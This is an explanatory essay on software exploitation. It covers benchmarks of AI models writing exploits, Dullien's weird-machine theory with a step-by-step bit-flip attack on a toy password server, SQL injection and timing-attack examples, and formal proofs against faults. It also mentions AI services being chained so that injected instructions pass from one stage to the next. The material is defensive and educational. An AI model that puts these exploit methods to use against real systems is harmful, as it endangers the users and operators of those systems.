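*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) described tests of a new Anthropic model on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The company's previous model, Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a serious flaw and had a complete exploit the next morning. The company had not trained it specifically for this, and attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. The model sometimes failed. For example, it found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart but could not turn it into a working exploit.

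### What stops a model, and what does not

Anthropic ran those tests on its own model. Two benchmarks from university researchers followed in May, and the AI companies helped run some of the experiments.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with its normal defences switched on. It divided exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The publicly available models reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw and often caused a crash, but rarely built the reliable memory operations that come next. Among these models, only GPT-5.5 completed the final step, on one flaw, and only when it used OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview completed it on 18 flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) put Mythos Preview's total at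 21 when it included runs with extra prompting. One of Mythos Preview's exploits used a plan that Lee and another expert had once discussed and dismissed as too complex.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, tested a wider range of software, with 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Each agent received an input that triggered the flaw and had two hours to turn it into unauthorised code execution. They first switched the standard defences off, then repeated the successful cases with them on:

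| Model | Exploits, defences off | Still working, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

Defences therefore stopped most of the exploits, but by no means all. The totals somewhat understate the models' abilities, because some of the 898 flaws probably cannot be exploited. They also leave out cases where an agent got in through a different flaw from the one it was given, which Mythos Preview did 69 times and GPT-5.5 did 90 times.

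Neither benchmark includes iPhones, and many of the targets are JavaScript engines, where the attacker starts with a programming language. The results therefore provide little information about the problem FORCEDENTRY's developers solved, which was to build a computer from image-drawing commands without a programming language to start from.

They do support Dullien's warning that nobody can safely dismiss a crash as harmless. One ExploitGym flaw came with a five-line test that crashed only a debug build of V8 and produced an ordinary error message on the released version. GPT-5.4 turned it into full code execution, though without the usual defences in place. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) reports that Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws in the study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them,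 and for one of the "unlikely" ones it wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the system.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two skills that the announcements had tended to treat as one. For one of them, exploiting known flaws, it combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

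The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model. But the programme included up to $100 million in free use, so much of the rise may be due to people looking harder. Epoch AI also cited curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl is a single project that may have had few flaws left to find, but this fits Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Epoch AI thought the newer model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

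Bratus and colleagues wrote in 2011 that finding the way in was the hard part. The order is reversed for language models, which could find a way in before they could build the exploit.

### Patches as a starting point

Attackers can learn from a software update what flaw it fixes, and anyone who has not installed it is still exposed. Xiao and colleagues gave 18 Firefox patches and 21 Windows kernel patches to Mythos Preview, which wrote eight working exploits from each set. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each, and all eight were ready before Microsoft's automatic update service would normally deliver the patch to the first ordinary devices.

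In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presented five attack chains built by an unreleased model. Two ran the attacker's code in Chrome or Safari after a single click, and one ran it on Linux with no action by the user, as FORCEDENTRY had on the iPhone. These were laboratory tests, and the reported flaws had been fixed, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026). A month later, OpenAI reproduced 1,724 known Linux vulnerabilities and obtained 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). The run cost $1.2 million, or a little under $1,300 per exploit.

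Such abilities are also spreading beyond the companies that can restrict access to them. Jaeho Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026) reported that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, turned the fixes in six Firefox releases into one-click exploits before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated that recent downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

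Attackers are using these methods too. In November, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reported Google's finding that such a system had worked with no human in the loop, and *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the exploits had been used in real attacks.

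## A password server that one flipped bit breaks, and a version that resists

Some of the flaws in ExploitGym are probably impossible to exploit, but failed attempts can't show which ones. Only a proof could, and a proof needs an exact definition of an exploit. Dullien gave such a definition in his 2017 paper, which *What are Weird Machines?* lists as the most notable recent step towards a formal theory. He applied it to a toy password server that he wrote in two ways. An attacker who can flip one bit of the server's memory can steal a secret from one version almost every time, but gains almost nothing against the other.

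### The server and its two versions

The server accepts pairs of 32-bit numbers, a password and a secret. If it does not yet hold the password, it stores the pair. If it does, it prints the stored secret and deletes the pair, so each secret can be retrieved only once. To retrieve a secret, a user sends its password and any non-zero number in place of the secret. The server can hold 5,000 pairs. It prints 0 as an error message if either number is zero or if it has no room for a new pair.

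The intended machine has one state for every possible set of stored pairs. The number of such sets has about 80,000 digits, though the rules for moving between them fit in a few lines. A programmer who wants this machine has only a general-purpose computer, so they write a program that imitates the machine. Dullien argues that nobody can even define a software flaw without this distinction, because a flaw is a departure from what a bug-free version would have done. (*Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, which describes his intended machine as a model in the programmer's head, builds a rival definition on compilers.)

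The simplified computer in his example has 65,536 memory cells that each hold a 32-bit number. It can add, subtract, copy numbers between cells, jump to another line of the program, read input and print. It stores the program separately from the data, so no change to the memory cells can alter an instruction.

One version of the server keeps its pairs in a flat array of 5,000 slots with two cells each. To find a password, it checks every slot in turn. A slot whose password is zero is empty, and a new pair goes into the first empty slot.

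The other version uses linked lists, a standard design, to avoid searching empty slots. It divides memory into triples of cells, each holding a password, a secret and a pointer (the address of another triple). One chain of pointers links the triples in use and another links the free ones. To store a password and its secret, the server takes the first free triple. To release a secret, the server prints it and puts the triple back at the front of the free list.

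### Sane, transitory and weird states

Dullien uses two mappings to compare a real program with its intended machine. The instantiation mapping takes an intended state to all the real states of the computer that can represent it, and there are usually many. In the flat array, two stored pairs can sit in any two of the 5,000 slots, so nearly 25 million arrangements represent the same intended state. The abstraction mapping takes a real state to the intended state it represents. It is partial because many real states represent no intended state.

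The real states that represent an intended state are called sane. A running program also passes through half-finished states. When the flat-array server stores a pair, it writes the password before the secret, so for a moment the new password sits next to whatever number was in the secret's cell before. Dullien calls such a state transitory if it lies between two intended states and the program will reach the second before it prints anything, whatever further input comes in. An outsider can therefore neither observe a transitory state nor change where it leads.

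All other states are weird. A programming mistake, failing hardware or a damaged copy of the program on disk can lead to one. Xu (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening slides of a university course on software security, follows a program from specification to source code, machine code and execution, and attributes an error to the developer, the compiler or the hardware depending on the step where it occurs.

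The weird machine can then have the same formal description as the intended one. The standard description of a state machine that produces output has seven parts:

| Part | Intended machine | Weird machine |
|---|---|---|
| States | Every possible set of stored pairs | The weird states |
| Starting state | No pairs stored | The weird state that the attacker enters first |
| Final states | None, since the server runs forever | All sane and transitory states |
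| Inputs | Pairs of 32-bit numbers | Inputs from the attacker, possibly of a different kind |
| Outputs | 32-bit numbers | Possibly of a different kind |
| Rule for the next state | Store, release or refuse | The effect of the same code on a weird state |
| Rule for the output | The secret, or 0 for an error | Whatever the same code prints |

The weird machine stops when it reaches a sane or transitory state, because the program then goes back to imitating the intended machine. But the sane state may be one that the attacker had no legitimate way to reach.

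Under this definition, an attacker exploits a system by choosing a suitable sane state to start from (setup), entering the weird state (instantiation), and sending inputs that break a security property (programming). Dullien thought it likely that each vulnerability has infinitely many different programs that exploit it.

### A game with a password and a secret

The security property of the server is that nobody should get a secret without knowing or guessing its password. To make this exact, Dullien borrowed a method from cryptography and described a game:

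1. The attacker chooses a strategy, in the form of a program that reads the server's outputs and decides what to send next. The attacker can also choose several such programs and a probability for each.
2. The defender picks a password and a secret at random from all 32-bit numbers.
3. The attacker's program exchanges as many messages with the server as the attacker likes.
4. The defender stores the password and secret on the server.
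5. The attacker's program exchanges more messages with the server, and wins if the defender's secret appears among the outputs.

The server is secure if the attacker's chance of winning is at most the total number of requests they send, before and after step 4, divided by 2³². This is roughly the chance they would have by trying one password after another. With a million requests, it would be at most about one in 4,300.

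In the extended game, the attacker can also stop the server at any moment in step 5, flip one bit of their choice in memory, and let it continue. They cannot change the first seven cells, which act as a processor's registers. In Dullien's 2016 talk, the attacker could flip the bit only while the server was waiting for input. He deliberately made the attacker unrealistically precise, because a program that withstands a strong attacker also withstands weaker ones. But this attacker is weaker than many real ones in one respect, since an ordinary buffer overflow can change hundreds of cells at once. His results do not extend to that case.

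### Stealing the secret from the linked list

Suppose the attacker stores three pairs on the linked-list server. The pairs go into the triples that start at cells 0, 3 and 6, counting from the first cell after the registers. The defender's pair goes into the triple at cell 9, and the next free triple starts at cell 12.

The attacker now collects the third secret and then the second, which frees the triples at cells 6 and 3, and stores two new pairs. The server reuses the most recently freed triple first, so the new pairs land at cells 3 and 6. All this shuffling changes the order of the list. In the version traced here, a new triple joins the end of the list of used triples, so the server now reaches the defender's triple before it reaches the attacker's two new ones. (In the program that Dullien printed, new triples join the front, and the same trick works with a different setup.) In the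 order in which the server searches them, the triples are:

| Cells | Password | Secret | Pointer to next triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Attacker's first | Attacker's first | 9 |
| 9–11 | Defender's | Defender's | 3 |
| 3–5 | Attacker's fourth | Attacker's fourth | 6 |
| 6–8 | Attacker's fifth | Attacker's fifth | End of list |

The attacker has sent seven ordinary requests, and the server is still in a sane state. Then, as Xu points out, the attacker flips the lowest bit of cell 5, which turns the pointer there from 6 into 7. The server now reads the last triple in the list from one cell too late, taking cell 7 as the triple's password, cell 8 as its secret and cell 9 as its pointer. But cell 7 holds the attacker's fifth secret, cell 8 a pointer, and cell 9 the defender's password.

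The attacker sends their fifth secret as if it were a password. The server follows the list to cell 7 and finds a match. It prints the contents of cell 8, which is a useless pointer, and then releases the misread triple. To put a triple at the front of the free list, the server writes the address of the triple previously at the front, here 12, into the released triple's pointer cell. It takes cell 9 to be that pointer cell, so it overwrites the defender's password with 12.

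Finally, the attacker sends 12 as a password. The server reaches the defender's triple, finds that the password matches, and prints the defender's secret.

The attack takes nine requests and one flipped bit. Without the flip, nine requests would succeed with a probability of at most one in 477 million. The two requests after the flip are a short program for the weird machine. The first, its only interesting instruction, replaces the defender's password, which the attacker never learns, with a number the attacker can work out in advance.

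### Why the flat array resists

The flat array has no pointers, so a flipped bit can only change a password or a secret. Dullien's proof covers each possible change and shows that an attacker who can't flip bits could have achieved the same result with ordinary requests.

Suppose first that the bit is in one of the attacker's own pairs. An attacker who cannot flip bits can get the same result by collecting the pair and storing it again with that bit changed. The server puts a new pair into the first empty slot, so the attacker first fills any earlier empty slots with dummy pairs. This puts the changed pair back into its old slot, and the attacker then collects the dummies. There are at most 4,999 dummies, so this takes at most 10,000 requests, two for each dummy and two for the change itself.

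If the attacker flips a bit in the defender's password, the new password is just as hard to guess. If the bit is in the defender's secret, the attacker damages the secret but still cannot read it. Most of these changes take the server from one sane state to another, along a path that the designer did not intend.

Two kinds of flip in an occupied slot lead to weird states. One makes two stored passwords equal, which the intended machine never allows. The server searches the slots in order, so whoever sends that password gets the secret from the earlier slot and can then ask again for the other. An attacker who knows both original passwords could have collected the same secrets in the same order without the flip. If one of the passwords was the defender's, the flip took extreme luck, and guessing a password one bit away from the attacker's own would have taken the same luck. The other kind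 of flip turns a secret with a single 1 bit into zero. The server prints that zero once and returns to a sane state, but anyone can already make it print a zero by sending a bad request.

The preprint's list of possible changes leaves out flips in an empty slot, but Dullien's 2016 slides cover them. If the flip gives an empty slot a password, the server prints 0 to anyone who sends that password and then treats the slot as empty again. If the flip puts a number in the slot's secret cell instead, the server still treats the slot as empty and overwrites the number when it next uses the slot.

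### How much the flipped bit is worth

An attacker who can't flip bits needs at most 10,000 extra requests to imitate one who can flip a single bit. The original bound still applies to the imitation, so an attacker who sends *n* requests and flips a bit succeeds with probability at most (*n* + 10,000) / 2³². The flip therefore adds at most 10,000 / 2³², or about 2.3 in a million, to the attacker's chance of success, whereas a flip against the linked list makes success nearly certain.

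The preprint ends with a slightly different claim, that an attacker with a bit flip can do no better than *n* / 2³¹, twice the ordinary bound. This is not quite right, because the proof by contradiction works only if 2*n* is at least *n* + 10,000, which means that the attacker must send at least 10,000 requests. Stating the weaker bound fixes the problem, and the difference between the two servers remains large. Dullien also gave no proof that his list of possible changes was complete, saying that readers could check this by inspecting the code.

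According to the description, the server clears both cells of a pair when it releases the secret, but the program in the preprint clears only the password and leaves the secret in memory. If the defender has collected their secret and no new pair has reused the slot, an attacker can flip the lowest bit of the empty password cell from 0 to 1, send 1 as a password and receive the defender's secret. This does not contradict the proof, because the defender in the game stores a secret but never collects it, but it would matter to a user who thought that the server had deleted the secret. One additional instruction would prevent it.

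### What pointers cost

Both versions imitate the same intended machine, but the more sophisticated one fails because its linked list relies on indirection, where the number in one memory cell determines which other cell the program will use. A wrong pointer in the list makes the server apply its rules to the wrong cells, which can create more wrong pointers. A wrong number in the flat array doesn't redirect the server this way. Dullien suspected that flipping a bit in a linked list in memory may already be enough for "anything can happen", provided the attacker can also make the program add and remove entries.

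The flat array resists corruption but is slower to search, because the server has to check all 5,000 slots to determine that a password is new, even if it holds only three pairs. Dullien proposed a research programme on this trade-off, to study which data structures can withstand which kinds of memory corruption and how much slower they are.

He also distinguished two properties that are easy to confuse. A program is provably correct if no input can bring it into a weird state. It is unexploitable by a particular attacker if every weird state that attacker can reach leads harmlessly back to a sane one. Even if the linked-list server were correct, a flipped bit would still expose its secret.

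### Experts who were sure

Security experts often misjudge whether a flaw can be exploited. Dullien listed flaws that much of the field was convinced were useless to attackers, including bugs in the mail program Sendmail and an error that made the Apache web server copy a "negative" number of bytes. Another was Rowhammer, a defect in memory chips that flips bits at random. Dullien and Mark Seaborn used it in 2015 to gain control of an operating system's kernel.

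He thought these misjudgements had a common cause. Calling a flaw harmless means claiming that no harmful program exists for a computer that nobody has programmed before, whichever weird state the attacker starts from.

### Attacks that never divert the program

The attacker never makes either version of the server jump anywhere its code does not allow. Control-flow integrity, one of the most popular mitigations, checks for such jumps, so it would not have detected the attack that leaked the defender's secret from the linked-list server.

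According to Dullien, control flow receives so much attention because attackers like to take over the processor's next-instruction address, and defenders respond to what attackers do. Taking over that address lets attackers program an ordinary, documented processor instead of an awkward weird machine. But the only thing perfect control-flow integrity clearly prevents is a program making requests to the operating system out of their normal order, and an attacker can do a great deal of damage without doing that.

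*How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (2025) is more optimistic about mitigations. It argues that four kinds of protection, including control-flow integrity and a similar guarantee for the stack, would together prevent nearly all remote attacks that take complete control of a C or C++ program. It accepts that attackers could still change the program's behaviour by corrupting memory. The attack on the linked list works this way, so the disagreement is largely about which attacks matter most. Preventing complete takeover is a huge gain for a web browser, but it may not be enough for a server whose only job is to keep secrets.

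### Banning one phrase

Dullien compared a mitigation that blocks one way of attacking a flaw to "blacklisting a particular programming language idiom". A programmer who can no longer use one idiom will usually find another way to write the same program. Occasionally an idiom has no substitute, but he thought the odds favoured the attacker.

Finding the replacement takes work, so people often defend mitigations by saying they "raise the bar". Dullien wanted to know how much work a mitigation adds, whether attackers must do it once or for every new exploit, and whether the gain is worth the loss of speed and the added complexity. He feared that attackers often do the work only once, because they can add each workaround to the libraries they build up for a target. In his view, career incentives do not help, because defenders are promoted for new countermeasures against specific techniques and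 attackers are promoted for getting around them.

The ExploitGym results are evidence that mitigations make exploitation harder, but the benchmark did not test how much faster an attacker becomes after beating the same defences several times.

Dullien had similar doubts about randomising the layout of memory. Randomness makes a weird machine harder to program, but someone who attacks the same target many times may find program fragments that work whatever the layout. He suspected that adding randomness beyond the usual random placement of code and data would soon bring little benefit, unless defenders could also stop attackers from reading crucial parts of memory.

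He preferred mitigations that detect corruption and shut the program down, whatever the attacker planned to do next. A stack cookie, for example, is a secret value that the program places next to a return address and checks before using the address. An overflow that runs through the cookie to the address changes the cookie, so the program stops. Such a check keeps the attacker from reaching weird states, instead of blocking one way of using them.

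### Proofs about real programs

The password server is tiny, and extending this kind of proof to real software has been slow. In an October 2018 post, *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird*, the security company Trail of Bits proposed tools that would automatically find weird machines in browsers and operating systems, and might prove that nobody can exploit a particular flaw. It acknowledged that such tools did not exist yet.

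Its example was a short function for linked lists, which sets an item's pointer if the pointer is empty and otherwise returns it. The programmer expects the function to receive list items, but the machine code accepts any address. An attacker who has corrupted a pointer can therefore use the function to read or write memory elsewhere. The company added a check that both objects are list items, which stops the program if they are not.

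Most machine-checked proofs about software, in which a computer verifies every step, concern correctness. A recent example is *SafeJIT* (2026), which covers a small JavaScript engine with a just-in-time compiler, a component that translates JavaScript into machine code while the program runs. Microsoft found that about 45% of the vulnerabilities recorded since 2019 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, involved this type of compiler. The *SafeJIT* proof, written in the proof checker Lean, shows that the engine's executable files never get stuck on any input, meaning they never reach a state for which the rules define no next step. This rules out a class of software routes into a weird state, but the proof does not cover what the engine would do if a hardware fault put it into one.

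Researchers who study deliberate hardware faults have come closer to Dullien's question. Attackers with physical access to a smartcard can disturb its power supply or aim a laser at the chip to make it malfunction at a chosen moment. Pesin, Boulmé and colleagues (2025), in *Formally verified hardening of C programs against hardware fault injection*, added two defences to CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The defences insert checks on the program's control flow. Pesin and colleagues proved that these checks don't change the program's behaviour when no fault occurs, and that when one of the modelled faults occurs, either the program catches it or the fault has no observable effect.

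That result is about control flow, which the attack on the linked list never disturbed. Chamois-CompCert's *The CompCert verified compiler* describes a third defence in the same project, load duplication, meant to protect data from being altered as the program loads it from memory.

Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026), in *LAPSE*, worked directly on machine code and studied a different fault, in which the processor skips one instruction. They hardened two routines from encryption libraries, one from OpenSSL that compares two stretches of memory and one from BearSSL that copies memory if a condition holds. They first altered the routines by hand so that each instruction appeared twice. This works only for instructions that have the same effect whether they run once or twice. Adding 1 to a register twice adds 2, so they split the addition into two steps that are each safe to repeat, putting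 the sum into a spare register and then copying it back. With the proof checker Rocq, they then proved that both routines still give the right result if the processor skips any single instruction. For the OpenSSL routine, they extended the proof to two skips, provided the skips are not consecutive.

They also verified a password checker that compares the password three times and takes a majority vote, so that a fault in one comparison cannot change the answer. This was much harder than the other two proofs, because they had not duplicated every instruction in the comparison routine and had to follow the effects of a fault in the first, second or third call. An expert needed about an hour for the ordinary correctness proof of the duplicated OpenSSL routine and another 15 minutes to account for faults. The proofs for the password checker took a less experienced user 12 hours.

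This result is stronger than Dullien's in one way, because Averill and colleagues showed that the program still does its job after a fault, whereas the flat-array server can misbehave as long as it doesn't reveal the secret. But their attacker cannot change memory. They left memory corruption to future work, and suggested proving properties of programs that keep two copies of their data, further apart than a single fault can reach, and compare them before use. They considered 8,192 bytes a sensible limit on that reach, because a row of cells in a modern memory chip is usually that long.

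Another approach is to accept that part of a program may end up in a weird state and prove that the damage stays there. CHERI, a hardware design, replaces plain addresses with capabilities, which are pointers that software cannot forge and that carry a record of the memory they may access. If each pointer in the linked-list server covered only its own triple, the attack would fail when the server tried to write to cell 9, because a pointer to the triple at cell 6 would cover only cells 6 to 8. *Griotte* (2026) presents a system that uses such hardware to divide software into compartments, and includes a proof about the code that passes control between them. The proof holds even when the code on the other side is unknown. A compartment that an attacker has taken over should then be able to damage only what other compartments have explicitly given it.

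This kind of proof relies on the hardware to enforce the record in each capability, but an attacker who can flip any bit can target that record. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) models this attack in an emulator, where one flipped bit can make an invalid capability valid again and another can extend the region of memory that a capability covers.

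## A database query and a compiler: exploits as failures of translation

Dullien's definition of a weird state needs an intended machine to compare the program with. He could write one out for a password server with a few rules, but nobody does this for a web browser, where the intended machine is at best a rough idea in the programmers' heads. In *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, Jennifer Paykin, Eric Mertens and colleagues at the company Galois instead took the source code as the statement of what the programmer meant, and looked for exploits in the behavior that becomes possible when a compiler translates that code into a lower-level language.

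### A number that becomes text

One example is a database query. The source program reads a user number and asks the database for the matching row of a table called Users. The compiled program builds this query as text by adding whatever the user typed to the end of "SELECT * FROM Users WHERE UserId = ", then sends the result to the database.

If the user types 7, both versions return the row for user 7. If the user types "0 OR true", the database receives a request for every row where either the user number is 0 or the condition "true" holds. That condition always holds, so the database returns the whole table. This attack is called SQL injection, after the standard language for database queries. Prompt injection against language models is named after it.

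The exploit is possible because the source program has a number where the compiled program has text, and text can contain more of the query language. The program joins two pieces of text correctly, the database correctly answers the query it receives, and nothing corrupts the computer's memory.

*Intrinsic Propensity for Vulnerability in Computers?* (2021) describes a similar attack on a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that simulates any other machine from a description on its tape. The simulated machine's input should contain only 0s and 1s, but the simulator also uses letters on the same tape for its own bookkeeping. An input containing those letters made the simulator run a small program supplied by the attacker.

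### Exploits defined by behaviour

Paykin and colleagues call the piece of program under attack a component. Everything it is linked with, such as the code that calls it or the person who supplies its input, is its context. Together they form a whole program, whose behaviour is what an observer can see of it. For a C program, this is the set of possible records of input and output. For a query, it is a function from each database to the table the query would return.

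An attacker's context is an exploit if no context written in the source language could make the component behave in the same way. In symbols, V is the component, V↓ its compiled version, A the attacker's context and C any context in the source language. B(C[V]) is the behaviour of V linked with C, and ↦ means "corresponds to". Then

A is an exploit of V if there is no C such that B(C[V]) ↦ B(A[V↓]).

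The arrow is needed because the two languages may describe the same behaviour differently. For example, a source program's "true" may be a 1 in the compiled program, and a compiled program's −1 may correspond to nothing in the source. The weird machine of V is the set of all behaviours that its exploits produce, whereas Dullien's weird machine is a computer with states.

In the database example, a source context can supply only a number, and every number gives a query for a single user, but "0 OR true" gives a query for all users. It is an exploit even if the table has only one row today, because the query's behaviour includes its results on every database it could run on.

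The definition also depends on which attackers the analysis considers, as Dullien's does. One analysis might let an attacker write fixed values to memory but not divert the program, while another might allow only ordinary input.

A flaw in Java shows how a compiler can make possible an attack that the source language does not allow. Java lets a programmer mark data as private to one class, a unit of code, and lets a second class nested inside the first use it. The machine that runs compiled Java did not support nesting, so the compiler gave the nested class access by adding a hidden function that could change the private data. No Java program could call this function, but an attacker could write compiled code by hand that did. Paykin and colleagues note that this was still possible in Java 8.

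The definition can be stricter than a security engineer would want. If the source language assumes unlimited memory and the real computer runs out, the resulting error has no counterpart in the source language, so any context that causes it counts as an exploit.

### Which compilers have no exploits

In this theory, a property is any set of behaviours, such as "the query returns rows for at most one user". Paykin and colleagues proved that a compiler has no exploits exactly when it preserves every property that holds against all source contexts. This means that if a component has a property whatever source code surrounds it, its compiled version must have the corresponding property whatever target code surrounds it. The theorem restates earlier work by Abate, Blanco and colleagues in terms of exploits.

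To prove this, first suppose an attack breaks a property that the component has in every source context. No source context can produce the same behaviour, because that behaviour would then have the property, so the attack is an exploit. Conversely, suppose an exploit exists, and let the property be the set of all behaviours that the component shows in source contexts. The component has this property in every source context by construction, and the exploit breaks it.

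People usually expect much less of a compiler. A correct compiler makes whole programs behave as their source code says, but the attacker's part of a program may not have come from the compiler. Even CompCert's machine-checked proof does not cover programs with undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array, for which the C standard sets no rules. In practice, the compiled program usually reads whatever is there, and exploit writers learn from the compiler's output what that will be.

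### Attacks that no single run reveals

The source program could never output the whole Users table in one reply. Paykin and colleagues call an attack that produces such a reply a trace exploit, where a trace is the record of one run. Other exploits are visible only to an observer who compares many runs.

A function that checks a password might first compare the length of the guess with the length of the password, then compare the two character by character, stopping at the first difference. In the source language, a caller learns only whether the guess was right, but on a real computer the caller can also measure how long the answer took. An attacker tries guesses of different lengths until one takes longer than the others, which reveals the password's length. The attacker then tries every possible first character. The right one takes longest, because the function goes on to compare the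 second character. The attacker repeats this for each position.

A password of eight lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities. The timing attack needs at most 26 guesses for each position, or 208 in total, plus a few to find the length.

A record of one successful attack contains some rejected guesses and then an accepted one. A very lucky guesser with no clock could produce the same record, so this is not a trace exploit. However, no source context can succeed this quickly whatever the password is, which is a claim about a whole set of runs. Paykin and colleagues argue this informally and do not prove it, though they also built a working model of the attack. They suggest that flaws of this kind may give attackers less power but be harder to detect.

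### A program that outputs a number

In their smallest example, the source language has natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and the values true and false. The compiler turns all of these into integers, which also include negative numbers. The component is a single command, "output x", and the attacker can only choose the starting value of x in the compiled program.

In the source language, x is never negative, so the output is never negative. An attacker who sets x to −5 makes the compiled program output −5, which no source context can make the source program do. This component's weird machine is the set of all negative numbers.

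A programmer might add a check that outputs x only if it is at least 0. The check changes nothing in the source language, because x always passes. In the compiled program it prevents negative outputs, but the program now outputs nothing when x is −5. The original command always outputs something, so the empty output is also weird. If the program outputs 0 instead, the attacker gets only what a source context could have got by setting x to 0.

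| Program | Output when the attacker sets x to −5 | Weird machine |
|---|---|---|
| Output x | −5 | All negative numbers |
| If x ≥ 0, output x; otherwise do nothing | None | The empty output |
| If x ≥ 0, output x; otherwise output 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Whether a missing output matters depends on what relies on it. The definition does not distinguish a leak from a harmless refusal. In the database example too, if the compiled program answered "0 OR true" with an error message, that message would count as an exploit unless the source program could also produce it.

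Negative numbers also let an attacker do arithmetic that a component was never meant to do. Another of Paykin and colleagues' components sets r to y, then keeps adding a to r and b to x for as long as x is no greater than r, and counts the repetitions. If the inputs are natural numbers, r can never shrink, but an attacker can set x to 5, y to 17, a to −5 and b to 0. Then r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2, and the loop stops after three repetitions. The program outputs 3 and 2, the quotient and remainder of 17 divided by 5. The attacker has turned the loop into a division routine without diverting the program from its normal path.

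### Behaviour compared with states

Paykin and colleagues translated Dullien's definition into their own terms by treating a state machine as the component and its starting state as the context. They then proved that every weird state is an exploit, provided that a real state does not count as weird when it behaves exactly like some intended state. Dullien does not impose this condition. In the last version of "output x", a −5 in memory represents no natural number, so Dullien would call the state weird. Paykin and colleagues would consider it harmless because it behaves exactly like a state in which x is 0.

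The behavioural definition also covers a case that involves no weird state. In the three-state electronic lock, a fault that changes the stored 0 to a 2 opens the door without the code, although both numbers are legitimate states. No source context can make that happen, so the fault counts as an exploit.

For Paykin and colleagues, code can break the rules of its language without being an exploit. One of their C programs reads two neighbouring 32-bit numbers as if they were a single 64-bit number. The C standard does not define the result, but with a particular compiler it equals what ordinary arithmetic on the two numbers would give. Since a legal program could have done the same, they do not count the trick as an exploit. They overstate their difference from Dullien when they write that he treats any departure from a program's proper execution as an exploit, since he also did not count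 the harmless weird states of his flat-array server.

More seriously, the two definitions differ in how they define security. Dullien's attacker wins by obtaining the secret, regardless of the source code. Paykin and colleagues define security by the source language, so a program that is insecure by design has no exploits. They admit that a program that always stores passwords unencrypted would count as unexploitable.

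They give a subtler case of a login function with the password "weird" written into its source code. The function stores the user's guess in eight bytes of memory directly before the password. C ends a string with a zero byte, and if the guess is exactly eight characters long, that zero falls in the first byte of the password's space. The function then copies the password there, overwriting the zero. When it prints the rejected guess, it continues into the password and prints "12345678weird". The attacker has stolen the password, but a source context that already knew it could have printed the same line, so the definition doesn't count the attack as an exploit. It would if the function had loaded the password from a protected file.

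Under a stricter definition, an attack would count as an exploit if it could distinguish two components that no source context can tell apart. The theft would qualify, since the attack could distinguish two versions of the login function that place the guess and the password in a different order in memory. But so would the harmless program that reads two numbers as one. Paykin and colleagues debated the question, chose the more lenient definition and said that some readers might disagree.

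### Several translations in a row

Real compilers work in stages, and each stage can expose a different weakness. Paykin and colleagues modeled this with four languages. Translating natural numbers to integers allows attacks such as the one on the division routine. Translating to a simple machine code puts return addresses in memory, where an overflow can reach them. Running the machine code on hardware reveals how long the code takes to run.

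An exploit of one stage is not always an exploit of the whole compiler. A later stage could remove the flaw by turning every component into the same program, or could happen to repair an earlier stage's mistake. If the other stages meet some conditions, mainly that they preserve every run the program could have had, a trace exploit of one stage is also an exploit of the whole compiler. Researchers can then study one small translation and draw conclusions about the whole.

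*Weird Machine Compositors* describes the opposite problem, a flaw in the whole system that no single stage has. Its examples are platforms that chain AI services and other software. The attacker's instructions are the inputs that survive the first stage and that the second stage treats as executable. The paper calls this mistake "trust laundering", because the second stage trusts the first stage's output even though an outsider supplied it.

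This does not contradict Paykin and colleagues' theory. If two translations each preserve every property against all contexts, so does their combination, because anything an attacker does to the final version has a counterpart one stage earlier, which in turn has a counterpart in the source. But two stages that are correct only in the weaker sense of handling their expected input properly can still fail together, as can the code that assembles the text of a database query and the database that answers it.

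### A proof that leaves out part of the machine

A proof about a program also describes the machine that runs it, usually in simplified form. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, lets a computer run programs from untrusted suppliers. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys a safety policy, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. This check is easy, although the proof is hard to find.

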